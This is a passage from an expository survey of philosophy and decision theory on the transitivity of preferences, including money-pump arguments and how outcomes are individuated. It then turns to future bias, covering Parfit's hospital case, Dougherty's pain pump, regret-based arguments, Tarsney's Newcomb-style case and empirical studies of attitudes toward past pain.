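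In another version, Filipović gives Herb a more ordinary reason. Herb expects shares in Italian carmakers to do worse than shares in German ones, because Italy was subordinate to Germany in the Second World War. This is a belief about returns, so if he also expects Fiat to do better than Renault and Renault to do better than Volkswagen, his beliefs contradict each other. Hume allowed that we can criticise a preference for resting on a false judgement, so a Humean can say that Herb is making a mistake without forbidding any preference.

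Broome is right, then, that a person's choices from pairs can't prove they have violated transitivity if we know nothing about what they care about. But transitivity may still constrain them. Dreier says that whether an action is rational depends on the preferences behind it, and that whether those preferences are rational depends on the person's other preferences. On this view, Maurice's imagined comparison matters to whether he is right to stay at home, even if he could never act on it.

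### Who decides how to describe the options

Mamou's own answer to Broome is that decision theory takes the description of a problem for granted and assumes that it includes everything relevant that the agent cares about. Maurice's preferences form a loop, and are irrational, if "home", "Rome" and "mountaineering" include everything he cares about, but not if he also cares about cowardice. Maurice can't say that both descriptions are complete. Mamou thinks that a separate theory of representation, not decision theory, should choose between them. Moderate Humeanism would then be safe, because it only concerns what follows once we have a description.

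An experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman shows what such a theory would have to settle. Participants choose between two programmes for fighting a disease that threatens 600 people. When the programmes are described by how many people they would save, most participants prefer saving 200 for certain to a one-third chance of saving all 600. When they are described by how many people would die, most prefer a one-third chance that nobody dies to the certainty that 400 die. The numbers of lives are the same under both descriptions. As Mamou points out, we can call these people inconsistent only if we assume that lives and deaths are all they care about, and that "saved" means the same to them as "doesn't die".

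Mamou also considers the theory of Richard Jeffrey, in which the value of something loosely described is an average of the ways it could turn out. Suppose that Maurice values the innocent home at 10, Rome at 6, mountaineering at 4 and the cowardly home at 0. If p is the probability that staying at home would be cowardly, then staying at home, with no more said about it, is worth

10 × (1 − p)

Staying home is worth more than Rome if p is below 0.4, and less than mountaineering if p is above 0.6. For any one value of p, the ranking of home, Rome and mountaineering is transitive. Maurice's preferences seemed to form a loop because p changes with the menu, from 0 when the alternative is Rome to 1 when it is mountaineering. The theory explains his choices once we know that he cares about cowardice, but Mamou is right that it can't settle whether he should.

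Filipović replies that if agents decide what is relevant, Herb can always say that the pairing is relevant to him. If a theory determines what is relevant instead, the answer depends on that theory, and we again need rules like Broome's. Those rules may also depend on local circumstances, since people in different places disagree about what is cowardly. Two people could then have the same preferences for the same reasons, yet only one of them would be rational.

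Filipović (2023), in *The Problem of Reindividuation and Money-Pump Arguments*, argues that Mamou's solution conflicts with the money-pump arguments philosophers use to defend transitivity, so its supporters must either accept Broome's conclusions or give up those arguments.

The conflict arises because a trader seems able to use Maurice as a money pump even after the split. Maurice starts with a mountaineering trip and pays a little to swap it for a trip to Rome. He pays again to stay at home instead. The trader then offers him the mountaineering trip, and because it would now be cowardly to stay at home, he pays a third time to get back the trip he started with.

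Broome thinks the third offer is unfair because it turns Maurice's innocent stay at home into a cowardly one. He compares it to stealing a man's shirt and selling it back to him. Filipović answers that the trader has no special knowledge and plays no trick. He adds that we can't use money pumps to recommend transitivity if respecting it can't protect people from this kind of trade.

But if Maurice knows all three offers in advance, he can protect himself by looking ahead, as Ruth did. Staying at home would lead him back to the mountains, and he prefers Rome to the mountains, so he stops after the first swap. He has paid for something he prefers to what he had, so he hasn't been money-pumped.

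### Choosing which friend to meet

Could an earlier choice make Maurice's imagined preference practical? Suppose he must decide on Thursday which of two friends to meet on Friday. Anna will invite him to Rome, and Bruno will invite him mountaineering. He can turn down either invitation and stay at home.

If he meets Anna, he will turn down Rome and get the innocent home. If he meets Bruno, he will go mountaineering to avoid being a coward. So on Thursday he is effectively choosing between the innocent home and mountaineering, although no menu contains both. Transitivity requires him to prefer the innocent home, so he should meet Anna.

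But if choosing Anna on Thursday already counts as turning down mountaineering, the innocent home is no longer available. On Friday he will choose between Rome and the cowardly home, and he will go to Rome. So his choice on Thursday is effectively between Rome and mountaineering. He should still meet Anna, but this time because of an ordinary practical preference.

Maurice meets Anna on either reading, so watching him on Thursday won't tell us which is right. Even on the first reading, his imagined preference isn't needed, because Anna offers him Rome, which he already prefers to mountaineering, and he would turn Rome down only for something he liked more.

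Odile makes a better test, because her other preferences don't settle how she ranks the innocent home and mountaineering.

| | Only Friday's refusal counts | Thursday's refusal counts too |
|---|---|---|
| If Odile meets Anna, she gets | the innocent home | Rome or the cowardly home |
| If Odile meets Bruno, she gets | mountaineering | mountaineering |
| On Thursday she should meet | Anna if she prefers the innocent home, otherwise Bruno | Bruno |

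If only Friday's refusal counts, her non-practical preference determines what she should do on Thursday. If Thursday's refusal also counts, she should meet Bruno whatever that preference is, because she likes mountaineering more than either Rome or the cowardly home.

For cowardice, the second reading is more convincing. If Odile met Anna so that Bruno couldn't ask her to go mountaineering, and Bruno found out, he would hardly think her braver than if she had refused him to his face. Other reasons for splitting an outcome work differently. In Sen's example, you may care only about what ends up on each plate. Your friend could then offer you a choice between having the big apple while she has the orange and having the small apple while she has the big one. The usual offer of one fruit or the other could never have given you that choice. But if you mind being the sort of person who takes the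 bigger apple, your friend's offer may not help.

Not every choice that leads away from mountaineering makes staying home cowardly. Suppose that years ago Odile chose between joining a museum society, whose members often invite each other to Rome, and joining an alpine club. Few people would say that by joining the society she turned down every mountain the club would have offered her. If she also thinks she did not, her weekends at home are not cowardly, and her preference between staying home without cowardice and mountaineering could have decided which group she joined.

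She might also be able to act on her preference through chance, as Ines did with the raffle. Suppose which friend she meets depends on a draw, and one ticket makes Anna more likely and the other Bruno. If picking the first ticket doesn't count as turning down mountaineering, her preference determines which ticket to take.

### Where redescription should stop

How far back should the description of an outcome go? One possibility is to include only what the person turned down at the last menu. A money pump can then enforce Dreier's requirement. Suppose that Maurice's brother Luc makes the same three choices as Maurice, but would rather go mountaineering than have the innocent home. He knows that a trader will make these offers in order, and that accepting either of the first two ends the matter:

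1. Pay ten pence to meet Anna.
2. Go straight to Rome.
3. Meet either Anna or Bruno, free of charge.

At the third offer Luc would meet Bruno, because meeting him leads to mountaineering, while meeting Anna leads only to the innocent home. At the second offer he would therefore go to Rome, which he prefers to mountaineering. At the first offer he compares Rome with the innocent home less ten pence, and pays the ten pence, although he could have reached the innocent home for nothing by meeting Anna.

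The money pump fails if the description of an outcome includes options Luc turned down earlier. He could have gone mountaineering through the third offer, so if he stays at home at any point he is a coward. He would then go to Rome if he met Anna, so he has no reason to pay for a trip he can have for free.

At the other extreme, a description could include everything that was ever open to the person. This would bring back the emptiness problem for whole plans, since transitivity would never conflict with anything that anyone planned to do. Different decision trees leave different things open, so no outcome could appear in two trees. Planned choices within one tree could not form a loop either, because each branch would end in a different outcome.

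Filipović suggests describing outcomes without mentioning the alternatives. Outcomes would be things that people can choose, exchange and end up with whatever else was on offer. A hundred stolen dollars could still be a different outcome from a hundred dollars received as a gift, but being at home would be the same outcome whatever Maurice had turned down. His preferences would then form a loop, and Filipović would accept that they can be rational, because transitivity need not apply in every domain. Maurice could choose by taking the first acceptable option he comes to. This proposal makes preferences easier to connect with choices, but it leaves something Maurice cares about out of the outcome and gives up transitivity as a general requirement.

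A Humean will want the description to include only what the agent cares about. This fits the definition of an outcome as including everything the agent cares about, and it seems the best of these answers. Its drawback is that someone could care about odd pairings of car shares. On this view, whether Odile could act on her preference between the innocent home and mountaineering depends on what exactly she minds. If she minds only refusing a mountain to a friend's face, she can act on her preference by deciding whom to meet. If she minds avoiding mountains on purpose, she may still be able to act on it by choosing which society to join.

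But suppose that she would feel like a coward if any decision of hers, however long ago, could have led to mountaineering or made it more likely. Then none of her choices could ever depend on whether she preferred the innocent home to mountaineering. She could also reverse that preference while keeping all three preferences that she does act on.

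## Preferences about the past

Preferences about the past are usually out of reach because the events have already happened, whereas Odile's was out of reach because of what she would count as cowardice. Most people prefer their pains to be in the past and their pleasures in the future, which philosophers call future bias. They call someone without this preference temporally neutral.

The best-known example comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), and *On Whether to Prefer Pain to Pass* (Dougherty 2011) gives a version of it. Suppose that a hospital patient, Nadia, will have either a painful four-hour operation on Tuesday or a painful two-hour operation on Thursday, but nobody tells her which. Either operation will leave her with amnesia for several days. She wakes up, sees that it is Wednesday, and can't remember whether she had an operation yesterday. Parfit expected most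 people in her place to hope that they had already had the four-hour operation, although that would mean twice as much pain. He thought this hope was rational.

On Monday Nadia would have preferred the two-hour operation. Her ranking has since reversed, although she has learned nothing new about how painful either operation is. The reversal looks harmless. On Monday, when someone could still have let her choose, both operations lay ahead of her, so she would have chosen the same one as a temporally neutral patient. By Wednesday the two patients' preferences differ, but neither patient can change what happened on Tuesday. The blog post *Preferring Pains to be Past* (2007) questions whether Nadia's preference, if no possible choice could reveal it, differs from the relief she would feel on learning that the operation was over.

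If Nadia's utility is the sum of one part for past pain and another for future pain, the first part cancels when she compares her options on Wednesday, as Ines's hope for rain did. Future bias can affect what she does only if something prevents this cancellation, as her attitude to risk does in Dougherty's example.

### Two pills

Suppose you hold a lottery ticket with an even chance of $20 or nothing. If you are risk-averse, you would prefer a ticket with an even chance of $9 or $11, which pays the same on average. Dougherty assumes, more strongly, that for any narrowing of the gap between the good and bad results of a fifty-fifty gamble, you would accept some drop in the average. You might, for instance, accept an even chance of $8.90 or $10.90, which pays ten cents less on average but shrinks the gap from $20 to $2. People who buy fire insurance from a profitable company seem to make a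 similar trade.

Nadia feels this way about pain. Dougherty changes the operations so that she will suffer on Thursday whatever happens:

- The early course is four hours of pain on Tuesday and one hour on Thursday.
- The late course is three hours of pain on Thursday.

The two courses are equally likely. On Monday a nurse offers Nadia a pill that will shorten Thursday's pain by 29 minutes if she is on the early course and lengthen it by 31 minutes if she is on the late course. On Wednesday the nurse will offer her another pill, which will lengthen Thursday's pain by 30 minutes if she is on the early course and shorten it by 30 minutes if she is on the late course. Each pill works only if she takes it on the day it is offered. She knows all of this from the start.

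The table shows how much pain Nadia takes into account on each day. For simplicity, suppose that by Wednesday she gives Tuesday's pain no weight.

| | Early course | Late course | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, before any pill | 5 h | 3 h | 2 h |
| Monday, after that day's pill | 4 h 31 min | 3 h 31 min | 1 h |
| Wednesday, before that day's pill | 31 min | 3 h 31 min | 3 h |
| Wednesday, after that day's pill | 1 h 1 min | 3 h 1 min | 2 h |

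On Monday the late course is the good outcome. The pill halves the gap between the outcomes and adds one minute to the average, which Dougherty supposes she will accept. If she wouldn't, he could design a pill that adds less. By Wednesday the early course is the good outcome, because most of its pain would be over. She now wishes she hadn't taken Monday's pill, since it made what is now the good outcome better and the bad one worse. Wednesday's pill narrows the gap by an hour and leaves the average unchanged, so she takes it.

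Because she took the pills, she will suffer on Thursday for 61 minutes instead of 60, or for 181 instead of 180, depending on which course she is on. She gets nothing in return for the extra minute of pain, and Dougherty calls her a pain pump.

A temporally neutral patient who disliked risk as much as Nadia does would take Monday's pill and refuse Wednesday's. She would still count Tuesday's four hours, so Wednesday's pill would widen the gap from one hour to two. The two patients have the same beliefs and the same attitude to risk, so they act differently on Wednesday only because they differ in how much they mind pain that is over.

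This can happen even if Nadia's bias is only partial. Once she has taken Monday's pill, Wednesday's pill will narrow the gap as long as an hour of past pain counts for less than 37½ minutes of future pain. At exactly that rate, the early course counts as 181 minutes and the late course as 211, and the pill swaps the two figures, so the gap stays at 30 minutes.

### No good moment to refuse

Nadia can see that taking both pills is worse than taking neither. Dougherty considers whether she could therefore refuse one or both, and concludes that her own preferences prevent it. They rank the four possibilities as follows:

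| Pills taken | Gap seen from Monday | Monday's ranking | Gap seen from Wednesday | Wednesday's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday's only | 1 h | 1st | 3 h | 4th |
| Neither | 2 h | 2nd | 2 h | 2nd |
| Both | 2 h | 3rd | 2 h | 3rd |
| Wednesday's only | 3 h | 4th | 1 h | 1st |

If Nadia could decide about both pills at once, she could refuse them both. But she decides about each pill on its own day. On Wednesday she prefers to take that day's pill, whether or not she took Monday's. On Monday, too, she prefers to take the pill, whether or not she expects to take Wednesday's. So looking ahead doesn't help her, although it protected the pizza customer from all but one of her swaps.

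Someone might urge her on Wednesday to refuse the pill because taking it will leave her a minute worse off than if she had taken neither. Dougherty answers that she can no longer take neither. She has already taken Monday's pill, so she is choosing between both pills and Monday's only, and she prefers both. Someone might also tell her to ignore her dislike of risk just this once, but Dougherty thinks this is bad advice because it asks her to act against her preferences. This answer relies on decision-tree separability, and anyone who thinks that a rational person can stick to a plan will find it less convincing.

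Suppose Nadia could arrange on Monday for the nurse to stay away on Wednesday. She would do so, even if it meant a little more pain on average, because on Monday she prefers taking only that day's pill to taking both. A temporally neutral patient would have no reason to make this arrangement. So what Nadia expects to feel on Wednesday about Tuesday's pain can affect what she does on Monday. Dougherty considers whether she is excused because her only problem may be that she can't bind herself. But the same excuse would apply to people whose preferences form a loop, because they could also avoid a money pump by binding themselves in advance.

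Nadia on Monday and Nadia on Wednesday, unlike Ruth at her successive offers, are like the players in a Prisoner's Dilemma, because they rank the four possibilities differently. This makes it harder to call Nadia irrational. People's preferences often change, and someone who votes for the left in her youth and the right in middle age has made no mistake in reasoning. Dougherty replies that such a voter has given up her old views, whereas Nadia endorses both of her rankings throughout. On Monday she already thinks Wednesday's ranking will be the right one to have on Wednesday.

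Nadia could redescribe her preferences, much as Maurice did to remove his loop, and say that her tastes never change because she always prefers pain that is over to pain that is still to come. Her two rankings would then no longer conflict, because they would be about different outcomes. But she would still suffer the extra minute on Thursday, which she could have avoided.

### Which preference is at fault

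If it is irrational to have preferences that make one a pain pump, then it is irrational to be both future-biased and as risk-averse as Nadia. Dougherty tentatively suggests that the fault lies with future bias. He admits that hardly anybody could be indifferent between having had root canal surgery and having it in a minute's time. But every reason he can find for preferring pain to be past just repeats that it would then be over.

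*Can We Turn People Into Pain Pumps?* denies that an irrational combination of preferences must include a preference that is irrational by itself. When someone's preferences among three meals form a loop, nobody concludes that one of those preferences must be irrational by itself. Dougherty had considered treating Nadia's case in the same way, but this seemed arbitrary to him because we already have a sense that loops are irrational and have no such sense about being both risk-averse and future-biased.

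The principle behind this worry, as the paper states it, is that if two preferences are each rationally permissible, it is permissible to have both unless we intuitively grasp what is wrong with the combination. But many people don't see what is wrong with a loop until someone shows them a money pump, and the pain pump is a similar demonstration that is about as easy to follow. If such demonstrations give us the required grasp, we have it in Nadia's case too, and the principle doesn't apply to her. If they don't, loops are a counterexample to the principle. Either way, it doesn't follow that future bias or risk aversion is irrational by itself.

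This is a good reply, and it leaves Nadia free to keep her future bias and become less cautious about pain. The paper gives two reasons to think that her caution is harder to justify than her future bias. The first, taken from Preston Greene and Meghan Sullivan, is that people usually justify caution about money by pointing out that each further dollar lost hurts more than the last, but in Dougherty's example every minute of pain is equally bad. Nadia can't say that a fifth hour would hurt more than the first, because by then she would have forgotten the other four. The second is that buying insurance need not involve her kind of caution. A disaster that also destroys someone's ability to earn costs so much that insurance against it may leave them richer on average.

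### Waiting to avoid regret

In *Rationality and Success* (2013), Greene argued that anyone who objects to preferring pleasures that come sooner should also object to future bias, because both lead to bad planning. Greene and Sullivan (2015) gave an argument based on regret. According to Bnefsi's *Future Bias and Regret*, they define regret as preferring that one had done otherwise. They also assume that if you know all the effects of your options, you may rationally avoid one you know you will regret in favour of one you know you will never regret.

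On Monday morning Jack wins a free dinner at a fine restaurant, which he can have on any night in the coming week. Every night suits him equally well, and the food will be equally good. If he is future-biased and goes on Monday, then on Tuesday he will wish he had booked a later night, so that the dinner was still to come. He will have the same regret after any night but the last. If he wants to avoid regret, he will therefore wait until the last night, even though the dinner would be no better then. Kauppinen points out in *Agency, Experience, and Future Bias* that if the offer never expired, Jack would keep waiting.

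In another of Greene and Sullivan's examples, Billy can have two cookies now or one later. If he eats two now, he will soon prefer to have one still to come, so he can avoid regret by choosing the later one. Greene and Sullivan think that both Jack and Billy are planning irrationally, and they blame future bias.

These cases are closer than Nadia's to the question of whether preferences about outcomes people can't change affect their earlier choices. On Tuesday, Jack can't change the fact that he ate on Monday. He books a later night only because he foresees on Monday what he would prefer on Tuesday.

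Bnefsi objects that Jack's regret would be temporary. Once the week is over, every night he could have gone is in the past, and he has no reason to wish he had chosen a different one. Bnefsi thinks that it is rational to avoid permanent regret, but that temporary regret doesn't give Jack a good enough reason to wait. This objection may be too hasty, since the nights are otherwise equally good and even a few days of regret could break a tie. But if it is only a tie, Jack loses nothing by waiting, and it isn't clear why waiting would be irrational.

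Billy does lose something. Bnefsi replies that Billy can't avoid regret by choosing one cookie, because whenever he eats it, he will wish he had put it off a little longer. Since he will regret either choice, he should make the one he will regret less, and have two.

Fixing a date for the single cookie would avoid this reply but raise another problem. Suppose Billy can have two cookies today or one on Saturday, and he values a past cookie at a fifth of a future one. If he eats two today, then until Saturday he will wish he had chosen the other option, because two past cookies count as 0.4 and one future cookie counts as 1. But if he waits, then from Sunday he will wish he had chosen two, because 0.4 is more than 0.2. He would regret either choice at some point, so Greene and Sullivan's principle about avoiding regret doesn't require him to wait. The principle applies only if past cookies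 count for nothing.

According to a more general principle, preference reflection, if you believe that you will later prefer one thing to another, you ought to prefer it now. Nadia knows on Monday that by Wednesday she will prefer four hours of pain on Tuesday to two hours on Thursday. Preference reflection would therefore require her to choose the four hours if she had the choice. But she also knows that by Friday both operations would be in the past, and that she would then prefer the shorter one if she cares at all about past pain. The principle doesn't specify which day's preference she should adopt.

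*Can We Turn People Into Pain Pumps?* adds an objection from Brian Hedden. Annie is deciding whether to walk to the swamp or to the headland, and she knows that she will be glad afterwards of whichever walk she takes. Under preference reflection, she should therefore prefer whichever walk she expects to take, so her prediction of what she will do would become a reason to do it.

The same paper considers whether the pain pump and the argument from regret are stronger together. Future bias causes problems when combined with either risk aversion or the wish to avoid regret, which suggests that future bias is at fault. But if Nadia's caution about pain is already hard to justify, we don't need to blame future bias for what happens to her.

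### Paying after the meal

Dougherty (2015), in *Future-Bias and Practical Reason*, looks for a case that doesn't depend on risk aversion or on trying to avoid regret. He compares pains and pleasures with other goods, such as money, instead of comparing past pains with future ones. His character Victoria counts five hours of past pain as equal to one hour of future pain, and she discounts past pleasure at the same rate.

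Suppose a woman is deciding on Friday whether to spend an hour on Saturday mowing the lawn or sunbathing. A tidy lawn is worth 15 to her, an hour of mowing −10 and an hour of sunbathing 10. Mowing therefore has a total value of 5 and sunbathing 10, so she sunbathes. Once the hour is over, she gives the experience a fifth of its earlier weight, so the sunbathing is worth 2 and the mowing would have been worth −2. A tidy lawn would still have been worth 15. She now ranks mowing above sunbathing, by 13 to 2, and regrets her choice, although the afternoon was as pleasant as she expected.

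Victoria has also volunteered to clear rubbish from a riverbank, which she finds unpleasant. On Saturday evening she decides that five hours would be her fair share. On Sunday she works for five hours, then reflects that those hours, now past, are equivalent to only one future hour, and goes back for more. Kauppinen describes a volunteer who keeps reasoning in this way, so that each extra stint counts for less as soon as he has finished it. At Victoria's rate of discount, the total would approach 25 hours but never reach it.

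Afterwards she goes to a restaurant that asks its guests to pay what the meal is worth to them. She is looking forward to 50 minutes of pleasure, which she values at a dollar a minute, so she gets out a $50 note. After eating, she values the same 50 minutes at only $10, so she leaves $10.

Dougherty thinks that it is irrational for Victoria to change her price. A dollar that she spends today won't be there for her tomorrow, so she needs a way of trading pleasures for other goods that she can accept at every point in her life. He then uses transitivity to extend this conclusion to future bias itself. Consider three situations:

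- (a) Victoria has just had a minute of pleasure and has spent a dollar on it.
- (b) She has had no pleasure, will have none, and still has the dollar.
- (c) She is about to have a minute of pleasure and has spent a dollar on it.

Before the meal, she is indifferent between (c) and (b). If her price must stay the same, she must also be indifferent between (a) and (b) and therefore, by transitivity, between (a) and (c). But a future-biased person prefers (c) to (a), because in (c) the pleasure is still to come. So a fixed price rules out future bias.

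Money connects a past pleasure with a future one here, as the bookshop connected the arcade with the café for Omar. But Victoria could also satisfy transitivity by keeping her preference for (c) over (a) and letting her price vary. A defender of future bias will recommend this and object that Dougherty has assumed what he set out to prove. Dougherty answers that we should first judge Victoria's behaviour without thinking about hospital operations. If it strikes us as irrational, we should at least become less confident that future bias is rational. He doesn't claim that this argument alone settles the matter.

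When Victoria is about to leave, the meal is in the past whether she pays $50 or $10, so its value should cancel out of the comparison. Her bias still affects what she pays because she has committed to paying what the meal is worth to her, and she takes this to mean what it is worth now. If she had committed to paying what it was worth to her beforehand, she would leave $50, however future-biased she was. She goes back to the riverbank for a similar reason, since she means to make a sacrifice of a certain size and measures it afterwards.

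People sometimes agree on a price after the work is done. Dougherty repeats an example from the philosopher Craig Callender, in which strangers in New York shovelled the snow in front of a house and then rang the bell to demand payment. If future bias guided their bargaining, they would ask for less than they would have asked before shovelling. But almost any preference can affect what someone does if they have promised to act on a report of it. Ines's slight preference for an even number of raindrops would affect her spending if she had promised to give a charity a sum that reflected how much she cared.

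Kauppinen agrees with the critics that Jack and Victoria are irrational, but he thinks a narrower rule than temporal neutrality is enough to explain why. If you act because you value something to a certain degree, you must go on valuing it that much unless you learn something new about it. If you never act on that basis, you may value it differently as time passes, at least where pleasures and pains are concerned. Victoria chose to sunbathe because of how much she valued it, so she can't value it less afterwards. Parfit's patient made no choice, so she may hope that the longer operation is already over.

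Two variants of the hospital case support this rule. Suppose that on Monday Nadia herself chooses the two-hour operation on Thursday. Kauppinen thinks that when she wakes up on Wednesday, she may be a little disappointed that it is still ahead of her, but she shouldn't wish she had chosen the four-hour operation. Now suppose she made the same choice, but on Wednesday a nurse tells her that, because of a clerical error, the surgeons have already operated. She had no control over what happened, and she may be relieved.

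Someone objected to Kauppinen that this gives too much weight to who made the choice. If Nadia's mother had picked Thursday for her, Nadia could wish her mother had picked Tuesday. If Nadia then learned that she had made the choice herself, she would have to stop wishing for Tuesday. Kauppinen doesn't find this odd. A sergeant can tell a soldier who complains about the work that nobody made him sign up, but that answer wouldn't work on a conscript.

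His rule would also prevent the pain pump. When Nadia takes Monday's pill, she acts on a ranking that counts Tuesday's pain in full, so she must still count it in full on Wednesday and will refuse the other pill. The drawback is that whether she may hope on Wednesday that the worst is over depends on whether a nurse happened to offer her a pill on Monday.

### When a choice is evidence about Tuesday

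In all these cases, the past does not depend on what the person decides later. *Thank goodness that's Newcomb* (Tarsney 2017) describes an agent who must choose between suffering a greater pain in the past and a lesser pain in the future. The title refers to Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in which a very reliable predictor has already foreseen someone's choice and acted on it.

Nadia could face a choice with this structure in her hospital. Suppose she wakes up on Wednesday with amnesia, and a doctor offers her an hour of painful treatment on Thursday. She knows that a predictor predicted her answer on Monday, and that the predictor is right 90% of the time, both for people who accept and for people who refuse. Surgeons operated on her for four painful hours on Tuesday if the prediction was that she would refuse, and did not operate if the prediction was that she would accept.

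Evidential decision theory tells her to weigh each outcome by how likely it would be given that she chooses a particular option. If she refuses, it is 90% likely that she suffered on Tuesday, and if she accepts, it is only 10% likely. Let w be the weight that she gives an hour of past pain compared with an hour of future pain. The expected pain of each option, in hours, is then:

accept: 1 + 0.1 × 4w = 1 + 0.4w

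refuse: 0.9 × 4w = 3.6w

If she is temporally neutral, w is 1. She should then accept, because accepting counts as 1.4 hours of pain and refusing counts as 3.6. If she discounts past pain as heavily as Victoria does, w is 0.2. Accepting then counts as 1.08 hours and refusing counts as 0.72, so she should refuse. Her choice changes from refusing to accepting as w rises above 0.3125.

Under causal decision theory, Nadia should consider only what her choice would bring about, and she can no longer affect what happened on Tuesday. If p is her probability that the surgeons operated, accepting comes to 1 + 4pw and refusing comes to 4pw, so she should refuse, whatever w is. In this case, then, future bias affects what Nadia ought to do if evidential decision theory is right, but not if causal decision theory is right.

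Tarsney uses his own case against one defence of future bias, that caring less about the past is a useful rule of thumb because we can't affect it. He argues that this defence fails if future bias can make a difference to which actions are rational. The other standard defence appeals to the passage of time, so it isn't open to philosophers who deny that time really passes. Without either defence, they may have to change their attitudes to past and future experience. A causal decision theorist could resist this use of a case like Nadia's, because on that theory her choice has no bearing on how much she suffered on Tuesday.

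Time travel would remove the dispute between the two theories. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Christian Tarsney on future bias and a possible solution to moral fanaticism*, Tarsney imagines someone who knows that she suffered a long series of electric shocks but can't remember exactly how many. She can now influence whether there were 1,000 or 1,010. There is only one history, and what she does now is one of its causes, so she wouldn't be erasing any shocks.

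Suppose that she can keep the number down to 1,000 only by accepting five shocks tomorrow. If she is temporally neutral, she should accept these five to avoid ten in the past. If she gives past shocks a fifth of the weight of future ones, the ten count as only two, and she should let them have happened. Her preference is then practical in Broome's sense, provided that a choice so far from real life counts.

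### Patients who act alike

Without time travel or predictors, some patients would make all the same choices with or without future bias. Suppose two patients try only to minimise their expected pain. They don't mind risk, don't try to avoid regret, and haven't promised to pay anybody according to how they feel afterwards. One is future-biased and the other is temporally neutral, but they feel the same about future pain.

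At the last choice, expected past pain is the same under every option, so it cancels and the two patients choose alike. At the choice before that, they both predict the same later choice. The pain they have already had cancels again, and they agree about the rest because it is still in the future. The same reasoning applies at each earlier choice, back to Monday. For instance, Wednesday's pill leaves the average amount of pain unchanged, so neither patient has a reason to take it or refuse it.

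Transitivity still limits which preferences the future-biased patient can hold together, as it did for Omar. But the temporally neutral patient shares all the preferences that the future-biased patient can act on.

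## Whether people discount the past because they cannot change it

Most people share Nadia's bias. Wheeler (2016), in *Preference for Past Pain*, asked 151 people whether they would rather have had a painful two-hour operation yesterday or have it tomorrow, and 89% chose yesterday. The practical irrelevance explanation is that people care less about past pains and pleasures because they can't change them. Philosophers often trace this idea to Hume, who wrote that since our actions can't alter the past, the past unsurprisingly never determines the will. But Hume was explaining what moves people to act, and he treated their feelings about the past as a separate question.

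*Future bias in action* (Latham, Miller and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two versions of the explanation. In the first, people evolved a fixed tendency to mind future pain more than past pain, because their ancestors gained by trying to influence the future but not by trying to influence the past. This tendency would not depend on what anyone believed about changing the past. Similarly, grass presumably tastes bad to humans because it has so little food value for them, but it would still taste bad to someone who thought it was nutritious. In the second version, people mind things less when they believe they can't affect them, and the past is just the most familiar example.

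If future bias is fixed, people who imagine being able to affect the past should remain as biased as ever. If it depends on their belief that they cannot change the past, they should become less biased, and temporally neutral if they fully accept the story and nothing else contributes to the bias. Philosophers had predicted both results. Dale Dorsey thought that even with a time machine, few people would accept a less painful operation today to undo a ten-hour one yesterday. Kauppinen thought that our intuitions about pain and pleasure are temporally neutral when we are actively choosing.

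### Ten thousand shocks

Latham and colleagues, including Tarsney, tested this with a time-travel story much like the one he told in his interview. Aliens called the Predictors have abducted you and given you several days of painful electric shocks, too many to count. Before they release you, they offer you one more. Once they have seen your answer, one of them will travel back a week and report it to the others. If you accept, they gave you 10,000 shocks before the offer, and if you refuse, they gave you 10,100. In another version, refusing means 10,001 earlier shocks, so the total is the same either way.

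Other participants had no choice to make. They read that the aliens had assigned them at random to one of two schedules with the same numbers of shocks. The researchers asked some people which option they would choose or hope for, and others which was better. They recruited 1,462 US residents online and kept 743 after excluding those who left questions unanswered or failed a comprehension check.

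The table gives the percentage who favoured avoiding the future shock.

| Question | Extra past shocks if there is no future shock | Can't affect the past | Can affect the past |
|---|---|---|---|
| What would you hope for or choose? | 1 | 76% | 60% |
| What would you hope for or choose? | 100 | 69% | 60% |
| Which is better? | 1 | 84% | 65% |
| Which is better? | 100 | 66% | 40% |

Future bias was weaker in every row when people could affect the past. On a seven-point scale where 4 is neutral, the average answer fell from 5.07 to 4.25. This supports the version of the explanation that depends on belief and counts against Dorsey's guess. The results also count against Kauppinen's guess, because 60% of people said they would refuse a single shock even if refusing meant they had already suffered 100 more.

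Latham and colleagues suggest that after a lifetime of being unable to change the past, people may not fully take in a story in which they can. The check on understanding wouldn't have caught this, because participants were asked how many shocks a person who refused would have had in total, not whether refusing would cause them. Someone who thought nothing could change the number of earlier shocks would pass the check and refuse, as a causal decision theorist would in Nadia's case with the predictor, even if they cared about past pain as much as future pain. A hundred shocks may also seem trivial when added to 10,000. So the 60% probably overstates how many people would still discount the past if they believed they could change it.

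The people without a choice present a harder problem for the belief version. They could affect neither the past shocks nor the future one, yet most of them minded the future one more. If people discount whatever they can't affect, they should have discounted both. A defender could say that people are used to having some control over the future and react out of habit. Latham and colleagues propose testing this by comparing future pains that people can affect with ones they can't. A prisoner who knew that nothing could prevent tomorrow's flogging would probably still mind it more than yesterday's.

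Some evidence also supports the fixed version. When 100 past shocks were at stake and people could prevent them, 60% of those asked what they would do said they would refuse the extra shock, but only 40% of those asked what was better said refusing was. Latham and colleagues suspect that many people can see the case for neutrality but expect to act on their feelings instead. A fixed tendency could produce that gap, much as people crave fatty food without thinking they ought to eat it. But there was no significant gap when only one past shock was at stake.

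### How much past pain people will accept

Wheeler tested Parfit's guess about longer operations by lengthening yesterday's operation while keeping tomorrow's at two hours. Of the people who had preferred the past operation when both took two hours, 61% still preferred it when it took four hours, and 31% did when it took sixteen.

In another of Wheeler's studies, 454 people considered the two operations in Nadia's original case. Wheeler asked different people on Monday, Wednesday and Friday of the same week.

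| Asked on | Four hours on Tuesday | Two hours on Thursday | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 10% | 82% | 8% |
| Wednesday | 53% | 40% | 7% |
| Friday | 20% | 65% | 15% |

The reversal Parfit described does occur, though it is weaker than he expected. On Wednesday, more people preferred the longer operation, but the margin was small enough to be due to chance. On Friday, both operations were in the past, so anyone who gave past pain no weight should have had no preference, but only 15% said they had none.

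*Pain in the Past and Pleasure in the Future* (Lee, Hoerl and colleagues, 2020) found a weaker bias. Participants chose whether they would rather be someone who had a painful injection yesterday or someone who will have the same injection tomorrow. On this question and a similar one about a dental procedure, all 38 adults in the analysis chose the person whose pain was over, as did 79% of seven- and eight-year-olds and 94% of ten- and eleven-year-olds.

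The researchers then raised the number of past pains to two, four, six, eight and ten, with one still to come. Most of the adults and children who had preferred past pain switched to preferring the one future pain as soon as there were two past pains. When the researchers repeated the experiment with new participants, starting with two past pains and one future pain, two was again the most common switching point. Someone who discounted past pain as heavily as Victoria wouldn't have switched until there were six. A minority didn't switch even at ten.

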